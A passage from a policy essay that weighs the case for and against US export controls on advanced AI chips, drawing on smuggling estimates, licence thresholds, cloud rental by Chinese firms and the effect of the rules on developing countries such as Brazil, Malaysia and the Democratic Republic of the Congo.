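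Even a country that clearly won its case might gain little. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. An appeal therefore suspends the ruling indefinitely. The WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* records that the United States made such an appeal again in early 2026, after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits. A country can get a hearing and a reasoned opinion, but it cannot make the United States comply. Kumar's fifth premise is legally wrong, though close to true in practice.

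### Why the shared system is blocked

Governments already have a forum for agreeing on export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its members draw up common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and each member applies the lists through its own laws. The lists cover items and do not single out countries. Bromley and Maletta (2026), in a background paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explain that every new item needs consensus. Russia, a member, has been vetoing additions.

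The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot easily remove Russia. The trade journal WorldECR (2024) reports that the arrangement has no working procedure for expulsion and that Russia would not vote for its own removal. Since 2024 some members have adopted controls on semiconductors and quantum computers outside the arrangement, which CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes as an early step toward a new system without Russia.

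Defenders of the American controls have a good reply, which is that a rule may never be adopted if the states it is meant to restrain must agree to it. Kumar's essay praises the change from CoCom, the Western bloc's export-control committee in the Cold War, to Wassenaar as progress, because Wassenaar brought in more states and published its lists. But Russia was one of those states, and membership gave it a veto.

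The reply gives a reason for Washington to deny Russia and China a vote on chip controls, but no reason to deny Brazil and Malaysia a say, since neither is the target. Reviving the Wassenaar Arrangement would not give them one either. Its 42 participating states include India, Mexico and South Africa, but none of the five listed countries and no low-income country. Governments could consult more widely without requiring consensus, but the United States has been consulting less. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments.

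### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kumar compares the tiers with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967, and its other members promise never to acquire such weapons. Developing countries complained that it presented an existing hierarchy as universal law. Chip controls could create a similarly lasting line between haves and have-nots and let the countries that led in AI at the outset decide who may catch up.

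In some ways the chip rules are milder than the treaty. They do not forbid Brazil to design and make its own advanced chips, although hardly any country could. The US can also move its line, as it did for China in January 2026, whereas the treaty's line depends on a fixed date.

But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better claim to consent than the export controls do. Governments negotiated it and could refuse to join, as India did. Those that gave up nuclear weapons got something in return, including a recognized right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Malaysia could not opt out of the November 2026 rule, which promises it nothing in return.

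AI chips and nuclear technology differ even more in their civilian uses. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations because bombs and reactors are different products, but the same H100 chip can help design a weapon or read X-rays. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers that the most advanced AI chips are under 1% of all high-end chips, so controls on them leave nearly all high-end chips unaffected. That is true of the number of chips, but those few chips do much of the world's most demanding AI work, including civilian work.

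Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants a chip agreement modelled on the treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be developing AI safely. He admits that critics may call this "an unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He replies that exclusion need not be permanent, because a country that met the standards could buy chips again. He adds that critics should compare the agreement with the existing American controls, which he expects to last, and not with free trade.

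Compared with those controls, an agreement with published standards and a way for countries to be readmitted would meet part of Kumar's complaint, but it would not necessarily give importing countries a say. Belfield notes that the scheme needs the active participation of only a few places that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the agreement of far more countries. Other countries would have an incentive to join the chip scheme even if they had not agreed with it at first, because they would want to keep buying chips.

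### Fair criteria would also sort countries

Kumar wants, at a minimum, a public and principled basis for the categories, a real part for affected states in setting the criteria, and some procedure for review. The essay concedes that these changes would sort countries in a new way, and that technologically strong states would still have the most influence over what counts as principled. Kumar cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps members with civilian nuclear technology, as proof that states can put a dangerous technology under international oversight, but also points out that the nuclear powers sit permanently on its board and do not face the same inspections as other states.

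The concession rules out the claim that sorting countries is wrong in itself. Any control that treats a smuggling hub differently from a careful importer sorts countries, and a control that treated them alike would be either useless or much harsher on the careful importer. Critics can still demand that countries be given reasons and a hearing. The United States could meet much of that demand alone, without the risk of a Russian veto, by publishing why it listed each country, what would get the country removed and who would review the decision.

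Some of the evidence would have to stay secret because it comes from spies or ongoing investigations, and Article XXI separately allows a government to withhold information when disclosure would harm its essential security. But the conditions for leaving the list are not intelligence, so Brazil could act on them without seeing the evidence for its listing.

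## The security case for controls that reach beyond China

Defenders of the controls argue that a rule confined to China would be easy to get around, because a chip, or a model trained on it, can do harm far from the country that imported the chip. Their argument does not depend on showing that countries such as Indonesia or Brazil are themselves threats. In a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sam Winter-Levy described the fullest version of this view as a "strategy of control". The article followed dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics in the United States and abroad.

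### The strategy of control

The strategy would limit the most advanced AI chips and models to the United States and a few close allies. In Winter-Levy's account, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom would certainly be included, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea probably would be. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would be excluded because their interests only partly match Washington's. Winter-Levy describes this strategy without endorsing it, alongside two alternatives, diffusion (selling American AI abroad as fast as possible) and leverage (trading access for concessions).

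The best-known argument for control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in a 2024 memo that AI could soon transform economic growth, weapons and cyberattacks. If breakthroughs come suddenly, even a short lead could decide who is safe. Supporters of diffusion think a short lead matters little because they expect AI to spread through economies and armies over decades, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. AI has advanced quickly since 2024, which supports Aschenbrenner's view of the pace of invention, but it is still unclear how quickly armies and companies will put the inventions to use.

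Chips are the obvious target for controls because every leading AI company needs them. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the AI policy think tank IAPS calls control of compute the most promising way to steer the spread of AI power. Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis for the RAND Corporation, similarly interprets the 2025 diffusion rule as using compute as a "strategic leverage point". Whoever supplies the chips, on this view, can shape where AI develops and on what conditions.

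Controls this broad also restrict US allies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, would bitterly resent being left out of the top tier.

Any advantage from the controls is temporary. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a developer shows that a dangerous capability is possible. As hardware improves and knowledge spreads, reproducing the capability costs less, and more actors find it worth having. Export controls raise the cost for a while. If the cost halves every year, for example, a control that makes the capability four times as expensive delays its spread by two years. Meanwhile, the number of actors to watch keeps growing, and enforcement may eventually cost more than governments will pay.

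Advocates of controls fear that chips will reach barred users, that barred users will rent chips they cannot buy, that more states will race to build the most capable AI, and that someone will steal models from poorly guarded data centres. The November 2026 rule is based on the first two fears. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the rule that companies from arms-embargoed countries could use large amounts of compute for models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on or disrupt computer networks, or spread disinformation. Officials listed Malaysia and Brazil only because of the risk of diversion and do not accuse either country of planning such uses.

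### How many chips go astray

Requiring a licence for exports to third countries lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave, which is easier than finding the chips afterwards. The benefit depends on how many chips go missing.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

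Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China. The first estimate began with court documents and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate sales channels or going missing. The researchers lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the estimated number of sellers inside China by the quantity each seemed to handle, which gave 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

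The result depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. There are also few reported cases, and two of them, one at the American server maker Super Micro and one at the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap between imports and inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips.

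Earlier estimates came out lower. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, ran a simulation that extrapolated from known cases. They estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converts all the figures into H100-equivalents:

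| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates support each other less than the table suggests. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese resale market partly on the CNAS method, so an error in the CNAS assumptions would affect all the estimates.

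Prosecutors have also brought larger cases. In early 2025, Singapore charged three people in a fraud case involving $390 million worth of servers, which CNAS counts as suspected diversion. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of those servers to China.

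Two more cases followed later in the year. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August in connection with 130 Nvidia B300 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. With the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,040 chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the October arrest of a California technology company's owner. An FBI official alleged that the defendant had sold servers to the Chinese government. These are all accusations, and courts may reject some of them.

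Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for diversion is almost six times the roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents that the diffusion rule would have let a middle-tier country import over three years. Defenders are therefore right that diversion is large enough to weaken the controls on China.

It is less clear that licences for whole countries are the best remedy. The American and Taiwanese defendants worked in places where the five-country requirement does not apply, though some of their shipments may have passed through places where it now does. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has few staff to spare. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. If the same officials must also review applications from legitimate Brazilian cloud companies, they will have less time to look for smugglers.

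### What Chinese companies rent abroad

A company that rents a chip can use it without the risk of smuggling it. Tan (2026) collects the main public examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

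In the largest single deal in Tan's account, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell-generation B200s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. At that score, INF Tech's chips come to roughly seven times the compute at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence, and Tencent's to 45 times. Japan is a close ally and is not on the list of five, so the deal supports a rule about customers that applies everywhere more than a list of suspect countries.

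The case for such a rule is that it makes little sense to refuse to sell a company a chip but let it rent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new requirement a "logical extension" of the old ones. Heim made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the diffusion rule, saying that people can use an AI chip without having it in their basement. Another guest, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. He said ByteDance and other Chinese companies were responsible for much of the Malaysian growth. Patel was probably counting projects still under construction, because industry estimates put Malaysia's capacity at only 1.4 gigawatts almost two years later.

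Tan gives four reasons not to restrict the rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese developers who use American cloud services. Washington can cut off access only once, so doing it early would give up a threat it might need later. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

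The November 2026 rule also leaves a gap in the United States. It covers exports and overseas data centres, but Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. Unless another restriction applies, a data centre in Virginia can still rent chips to a Chinese company on terms that would require a licence in Johor. A bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026. Until something like it becomes law, Malaysian operators can fairly complain that they face a licence requirement their American competitors do not. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

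The best sign that overseas compute matters to Chinese developers comes from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its GLM-5.5 model by the end of 2026, but the new restrictions could push the launch into 2027.

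These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and a total cut-off is the worst case, since officials will judge licence applications one by one. American companies were also restricting distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, so the chip rule may not be the only cause of any delay. Still, if Moonshot did release half as often, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, a real effect in a field where developers measure their lead in months.

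Extending the controls beyond China would slow Chinese AI without stopping it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that they did not prevent DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The paper credits better memory management and synthetic data for this. American hardware has still been hard to replace. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips for training.

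### More countries in the race

Another argument for the controls concerns safety and has little to do with China's army. Advanced AI may behave in ways its developers did not intend, or help people build weapons, and finding such problems takes time. Winter-Levy explains that American companies have a lead and most of the world's compute, so in theory they or their regulators could slow down to test a dangerous system. If several more states acquired huge clusters, each would face more competitors, which would make it harder for anyone to pause or for everyone to agree on precautions.

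The argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to be careful. Winter-Levy notes that competition between the United States and China already gives both sides reasons to cut corners. Keeping other states out might stop this from getting worse, but it would not make either country more cautious.

Few countries could join such a race anyway. In a separate set of recommendations, CNAS (2025) names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, as states that might overtake the United States, and proposes keeping something like national caps for them. It would let small quantities of chips flow easily to everyone else.

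Small quantities of chips are a different matter, because they would take years to train a model large enough to fall under the diffusion rule's controls. The rule controlled a model's parameters if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim told ChinaTalk that the compute for such a model would cost over $100 million, and the hardware perhaps $1 billion. The rule's exemption for small orders allowed about 1,700 H100s, which would need 4.7 years to reach that threshold at 40% of their peak speed. The 50,000 H100s allowed under a full national cap could reach it in about two months. The fear of a crowded race is therefore a reason to watch very large clusters, but it hardly justifies keeping a few hundred chips from a university in Dakar.

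### Stolen models

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but the result is a file that a thief can copy. Anyone who steals it gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips. Heim compares stealing a model's parameters to stealing the chips themselves. Because of this risk, the diffusion rule would have required trusted data-centre operators to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and to account for their chips twice a year.

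The host government might itself steal from a data centre. Winter-Levy cites Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 to steal sensitive information, and expects such operations to be easier against a data centre on the government's own soil. A government could even seize the building if it believed a breakthrough was near, which Winter-Levy compares to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 and Iran's nationalization of British oil interests. Rival powers such as China might also find it easier to spy in the Gulf than in the United States.

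This argument is serious for data centres that hold the best closed models, but it does not apply to a hospital in Lusaka that runs an open-weight model, because anyone can already download that model.

The argument from theft also fits the present rules badly. Microsoft or Google would be more likely than a local start-up to hold valuable American models in São Paulo, yet under the November 2026 rule only the start-up needs a licence. American owners may guard their models better, but a hostile government could still seize their buildings. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also abolishes the export-control category that the diffusion rule had created for model parameters. The danger of theft may justify security standards for certain data centres, but it does not explain why Washington treats American and foreign buyers differently.

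### Do the known cases run through poor countries?

The places involved in the known cases are mostly rich or upper-middle-income. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and has data centres in Malaysia. Singapore brought the $390 million fraud case, Taiwan prosecuted the B300 case, and the defendant arrested in October 2026 ran a company in California. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes Southeast Asian transit points in American prosecutions. The public examples of remote access come from Southeast Asia and Japan. Indonesia is the poorest country these sources link to a specific deal, and the World Bank classifies it as upper-middle-income.

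The pattern has a practical explanation. Twenty thousand H100s and their servers draw roughly 25 megawatts before cooling. An order of that size looks normal in Johor, where many companies run data centres, but would attract attention in a low-income country with no large data centre and an unreliable grid. Chinese companies that want to rent chips also need reliable power and fast networks, which are easier to find in Malaysia than in a country such as Malawi.

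Investigators find only part of the smuggling, however, and they may look hardest where the large orders are. If licence requirements make Malaysia and Singapore harder to use, smugglers may move to countries that have no such requirement, including poorer ones. The evidence suggests that low-income countries have played little part so far, but they might play a larger one if they became the easiest route.

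The evidence on diversion applies least to Brazil, where none of the alleged cases in Epoch AI's list took place. Patel mentions Brazil as a place where Chinese companies could gain access to chips, and ByteDance's data centre in Ceará may worry American officials for the same reason. But this concern is about remote access, which the worldwide rule on data centres already covers.

### Could the poorest countries have an exemption?

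Most low-income countries can import AI chips without a licence today. An exemption for low-income countries would help those under arms embargoes, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and would protect the others if the United States required licences for more countries. Defenders of the controls worry that any exempt country would become the next route for chips to reach China.

A ceiling on each country's imports would limit the damage from smuggling. Suppose the United States allowed each of the 25 or so low-income countries to import 1,700 H100s a year, about the size of the diffusion rule's small-order exemption, for a total of about 42,500. If all of them went to China, the loss would equal about 9% of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025. The real loss should be much smaller, because sellers would stop shipping to a country once its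 chips began to disappear. The ceiling would have to apply to the country as a whole, since a limit on each buyer would not cap the national total.

Even with the exemption, existing rules would require a Chinese company to get a licence before building its own cluster in Rwanda or renting a significant volume of compute there.

Officials could monitor the remaining risk at low cost if sellers had to report each shipment and change of owner, as CNAS recommends for all controlled AI chips. Checks built into the chips could help show whether they had moved. Sytsma argues that controls last longer when the cost of enforcement grows slowly as the number of actors increases. An exemption for small orders fits that argument because officials can skip applications for a few dozen chips and concentrate on orders of ten thousand.

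Countries under arms embargoes are a harder case because the United States may fear that a local army or militia will use the chips, and a ceiling does not remove that danger. In those countries, the exemption could cover only named universities, hospitals and aid organizations, and everyone else would still need a licence. Small orders also matter to smugglers. Press investigations describe Chinese dealers who trade in dozens or hundreds of chips. Smugglers would probably get some chips through an exemption, but far fewer than they get through existing routes.

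### Security as a benefit to poorer countries

Defenders can also argue that the controls protect poorer countries. If AI helped someone create a dangerous virus, the virus would cross borders, and the countries with the fewest hospital beds would suffer most. In late 2021, when most people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten in low-income countries had received even one dose. AI could also make damaging cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent. In 2022 Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, declared a national emergency after criminals locked government computers.

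Most low-income countries seem to benefit from the controls overall, because they give up little in return for whatever protection the controls provide. A farmer in Niger who will never use an H100 still has an interest in keeping AI from making biological weapons easier to build. Critics who count only lost compute omit this benefit.

The size of the benefit depends on who might carry out the attacks. China's government has its own reasons to fear a pandemic. Chinese compute is more likely to contribute to a home-made virus through open-weight models, which a terrorist group can download as easily as a hospital can. Moonshot has released Kimi models with open weights. If the controls delay its next model by six months, attackers have to wait longer, but so do developers in Kampala who would have used it for free.

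The benefit also depends on what governments do with the extra time. Sytsma recommends using it to build defences and to control the scarce inputs needed to turn a capability into harm. For a biological attack, this might include screening orders for synthetic DNA and setting up laboratories that can spot an outbreak early. The poorest countries have the weakest defences of this kind. If nobody helps to build them during the delay, those countries may be no better prepared when they face the same threat a year or two later.

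Critics reply that nobody asked these countries whether they wanted the trade, and American officials do not say that the aim is to protect Niger. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the October arrest, its head of national security promised to "protect the American advantage in the chips that power this technology". The controls may still help these countries, but they have little reason to trust that the help will continue when their interests and America's diverge.

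Defenders of the controls have a fair answer to part of the objection that other countries were not consulted. Every country benefits if dangerous capabilities spread more slowly, whether or not it helped slow them, so each has a reason to refuse to take part and leave the burden to others. A country that gives up nothing also has little ground to complain that it was not consulted about a policy that benefits it.

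Malaysia and Brazil are in a different position, because their companies face licensing requirements and lose customers for the sake of security that Japan, France and the United States also enjoy. If the benefit is global, there is no obvious reason for local cloud companies in Johor and São Paulo to bear so much of the burden. The security argument can justify the restrictions, but it also gives the countries that benefit a reason to compensate those whose companies lose business.

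## Whether the controls reach the chips developing countries would buy

Defenders of the controls often say that the rules cover only frontier chips, the few most powerful on sale, and don't affect ordinary computing. This is true for only some buyers in developing countries, and it usually depends more on the buyer's country than on the size of the order.

### Which chips cross the line

Belfield supports the reply with his figure that the most advanced AI chips are under 1% of all high-end chips. A share that small suggests that the total includes phone and laptop processors, which factories make by the hundred million. But a hospital group that wants to run a medical model for its doctors would choose among the data-centre chips that Nvidia and its competitors make, and the controls cover nearly all the recent ones.

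| Nvidia data-centre chip | Year | TPP | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | No |
| T4 | 2018 | 1,040 | No |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | Yes |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,840 | Yes |
| L4 | 2023 | about 1,940 | Yes |
| L40S | 2023 | about 5,900 | Yes |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,840 | Yes |
| B200 | 2024 | about 36,000 | Yes |

The L4, a small 72-watt card for running models and processing video, falls into the main control category even though its total processing performance (TPP) of 1,940 is less than half of 4,800. Under the 2023 rules, that category also includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, where performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The L4's silicon measures about 294 square millimetres, so its density is 1,940 ÷ 294 = 6.6. This second test is meant to stop buyers from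 assembling a powerful system out of many small chips, but it also applies to a clinic that wants a single L4.

The control threshold is fixed, but chips keep improving. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit operations has doubled about every 1.43 years. If scores grow at that rate from the B200's 36,000 in 2024, the flagship of 2028 will score about 250,000 (36,000 × 2^(4/1.43)), and a chip with a fiftieth of that score would exceed the threshold. Density also rises as factories fit more transistors into the same area, so small, efficient cards tend to cross the threshold early.

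Belfield's argument works best for a threshold that rises over time. He expects thresholds for regulating AI developers to rise so that they affect only a small number of frontier systems. The 4,800 threshold for chips changes only when officials amend it. Officials have shown that they can be flexible, but they did so for China. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the latest policy change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, although this counts the H200 as uncontrolled when Chinese buyers still need a licence for it.

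Individual researchers can get chips more easily than hospitals can. An exception called Advanced Computing Authorized covers controlled chips except those that are both made for data centres and in the main control category. In AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the 2025 diffusion rule, the exception applies worldwide except for Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based in them. The exception predates the diffusion rule, and neither Gayed nor Morrison Foerster names it among the provisions that the November 2026 rule deleted. If it survives with the same reach, a doctoral student in Cairo can import a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300, without applying to anyone. The card can fine-tune a model with several billion parameters but could not serve a national health system.

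### How large an order needs a licence

A rule that covers ordinary data-centre chips can still leave small buyers alone if it exempts small orders. The 2025 diffusion rule did. The text in AGORA allowed exporters to send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single final recipient, which is 26,900,000 ÷ 15,840 = 1,698 H100s. Beyond such orders, the three-year cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per middle-tier country would have applied. Some illustrative buyers would have compared with these limits as follows:

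| Buyer | H100-equivalents | Share of the yearly small-order allowance | Equivalent share of the three-year country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster (eight servers) | 64 | 4% | 0.1% |
| National research centre | 1,000 | 59% | 2% |
| Commercial data centre | 20,000 | 1,178% | 40% |

The university and the research centre would have fitted easily within the small-order allowance. Only the commercial data centre would have run into the limits, and three centres of that size would have exceeded the cap for the whole country. Defenders of the 2025 rule therefore had a good answer to criticism of the quantities it allowed.

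The small-order exemption limited total performance, not the number of chips, so it would have covered only about 750 B200s, and fewer chips from each later generation. It also applied only to chips sent directly to the final recipient, so a dealer in Lima could not have used it to stock chips for local laboratories. And it may not have helped countries that already needed licences, because a separate paragraph of the rule lists the exceptions exporters could use when sending these chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the list leaves out the small-order exemption. Read literally, the rule would have prevented a university in Egypt or Pakistan from using the exemption, though the omission may have been a drafting slip.

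None of this took effect, and the exemption is now gone. Gayed reports in an investor newsletter that the November 2026 rule deleted it along with the country caps. The newsletter is a weak source on law, but what the better sources cover is consistent with its account. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule removes a number of exceptions and keeps one called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. This exception is for companies that develop, make or store chips on their way to a customer, so a university that wants to use the chips cannot rely on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the five-country requirement includes an exemption for American companies but none for small orders.

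The new rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies only to compute supplied to companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau, so it does not exempt a small purchase in Brazil.

A Brazilian university that orders a single H100 therefore needs a licence. Under the unenforced 2025 limits, which critics attacked for rationing compute, it could have bought 1,698 in a year without one. The current requirement, which replaced those limits, also covers transfers within the five countries, so a bank in São Paulo needs American permission to sell its used A100s to a university in Campinas.

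In Kenya or Mexico the loss of the exemption changes little, because buyers there ordinarily need no licence for an order of any size.

### Training a national model on older chips

A country that cannot easily get H100s might use older chips and train for longer. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) calculated what this would cost in Brazil and Mexico, both upper-middle-income countries. They considered a model in the class of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model of late 2024, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They compared clusters of H100s and older A100s, each running for 90 or 150 days.

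The hardware and electricity cost $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s. The A100 totals were higher because an A100 does far less work per second, so the buyer needs several times as many. Electricity never exceeded $0.4 million. Every version stayed below the study's budget ceiling of $52 million, which the researchers based on the first-year spending of a Mexican public internet project. Every version also used far fewer than 50,000 chips, the national cap that never took effect.

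The study's arithmetic is inconsistent. Its formula gives 349 H100s for a 90-day schedule and 210 for a 150-day schedule, but its text gives about 350 for the 150-day schedule. Its cost table shows almost the same costs for Brazil and Mexico, although the study assumes that Brazil charges a 16% duty on the hardware and Mexico charges none. Applying the study's formula, prices and duties consistently gives about $9–17 million for H100s and $21–41 million for A100s, so the older A100s still cost more than twice as much.

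A bigger problem is that Malagon and colleagues assume each H100 runs at 55% of its peak speed for 8-bit operations. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. That is roughly 15% of the same peak. At DeepSeek's pace, a 90-day run would need about 1,290 chips, which would cost $55 million in Mexico at the study's prices, just over the budget ceiling. A 150-day run would need about 775 chips and cost $33 million. A100s would probably also fall short of 55%, so the exact difference between A100s and H100s is not very reliable.

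Even 1,290 chips would have fitted within the 2025 small-order allowance, so the defenders' reply holds for an ambitious national project, at least under the rule that critics have attacked most. Under the present rules, licence requirements vary by country. Mexico is in none of the controlled groups and can buy the whole cluster without a licence, while Brazil needs a licence to buy even one chip.

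Brazil would still need permission to buy A100s, which are just over the threshold. To stay under it, Brazil would have to use V100s. At 40% of peak speed, a 90-day run would take about 7,700 of them, all at least several years old and with much less memory than an H100. Planning a national project around V100s would make sense only if permission to buy better chips were unlikely.

The researchers defend such a model as something a government can audit and adapt to its own needs, not as a competitor to the best systems. That is the right defence, because a new model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would be about two years behind what anyone can now download for free. A country would have to value control over the training, or better coverage of its languages, enough to pay for its own model.

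### Which poor countries need a licence

None of the five countries that Washington added in November 2026 is low-income or lower-middle-income, though they have had most of the attention. The poorer countries subject to the licence requirement are in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The table uses the World Bank's income groups of July 2025, which classed 25 countries as low-income and 50 as lower-middle-income, and the US lists as they stood that year.

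| Position | Low-income | Lower-middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| Group D:5 (arms embargo) | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria | Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe |
| Group D:1 or D:4, but not D:5 | Yemen | Egypt, Jordan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| None of these groups | 15 countries, including Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda | 36 countries, including Bangladesh, India, Kenya and Nigeria |

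One or two entries may have changed. Vietnam was just below the upper-middle-income line in 2025. The State Department lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia late that year, which could move Cambodia to the second row. The licensing requirement would still apply, because Cambodia is also in Group D:1.

On this count, 24 of the 75 countries need a licence to import an H100. About a billion people live in them, roughly a quarter of the population of the two income groups. Only ten of the 25 low-income countries need a licence, but they include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Afghanistan and Yemen, and together have more than half of the group's population.

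Under the 2023 rules, officials by default refuse applications to send advanced data-centre chips to arms-embargoed countries. For the other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, they approve applications by default and use them mainly to see who is buying. If the November 2026 rule restored these review policies along with the licence requirements, Egypt and Pakistan face paperwork and delay more than denial, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo faces a near-ban.

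The embargoed countries now also face stricter review than China, the main target of the policy. Since the January 2026 change in review policy, which covered only China and Macau, officials can consider an H200 for a Chinese internet company on its merits, but they would presumably refuse one to a hospital in Kinshasa. It is hard to see a security reason for this difference. A more likely explanation is that large companies lobbied for access to the Chinese market and nobody lobbied for access to the Congolese one.

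Companies from the embargoed countries also need a licence when they operate abroad. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that this covers even the less powerful chips in the lower control category. A Congolese start-up that rents a server room in Nairobi therefore needs a US licence for hardware that a Kenyan company can buy without one.

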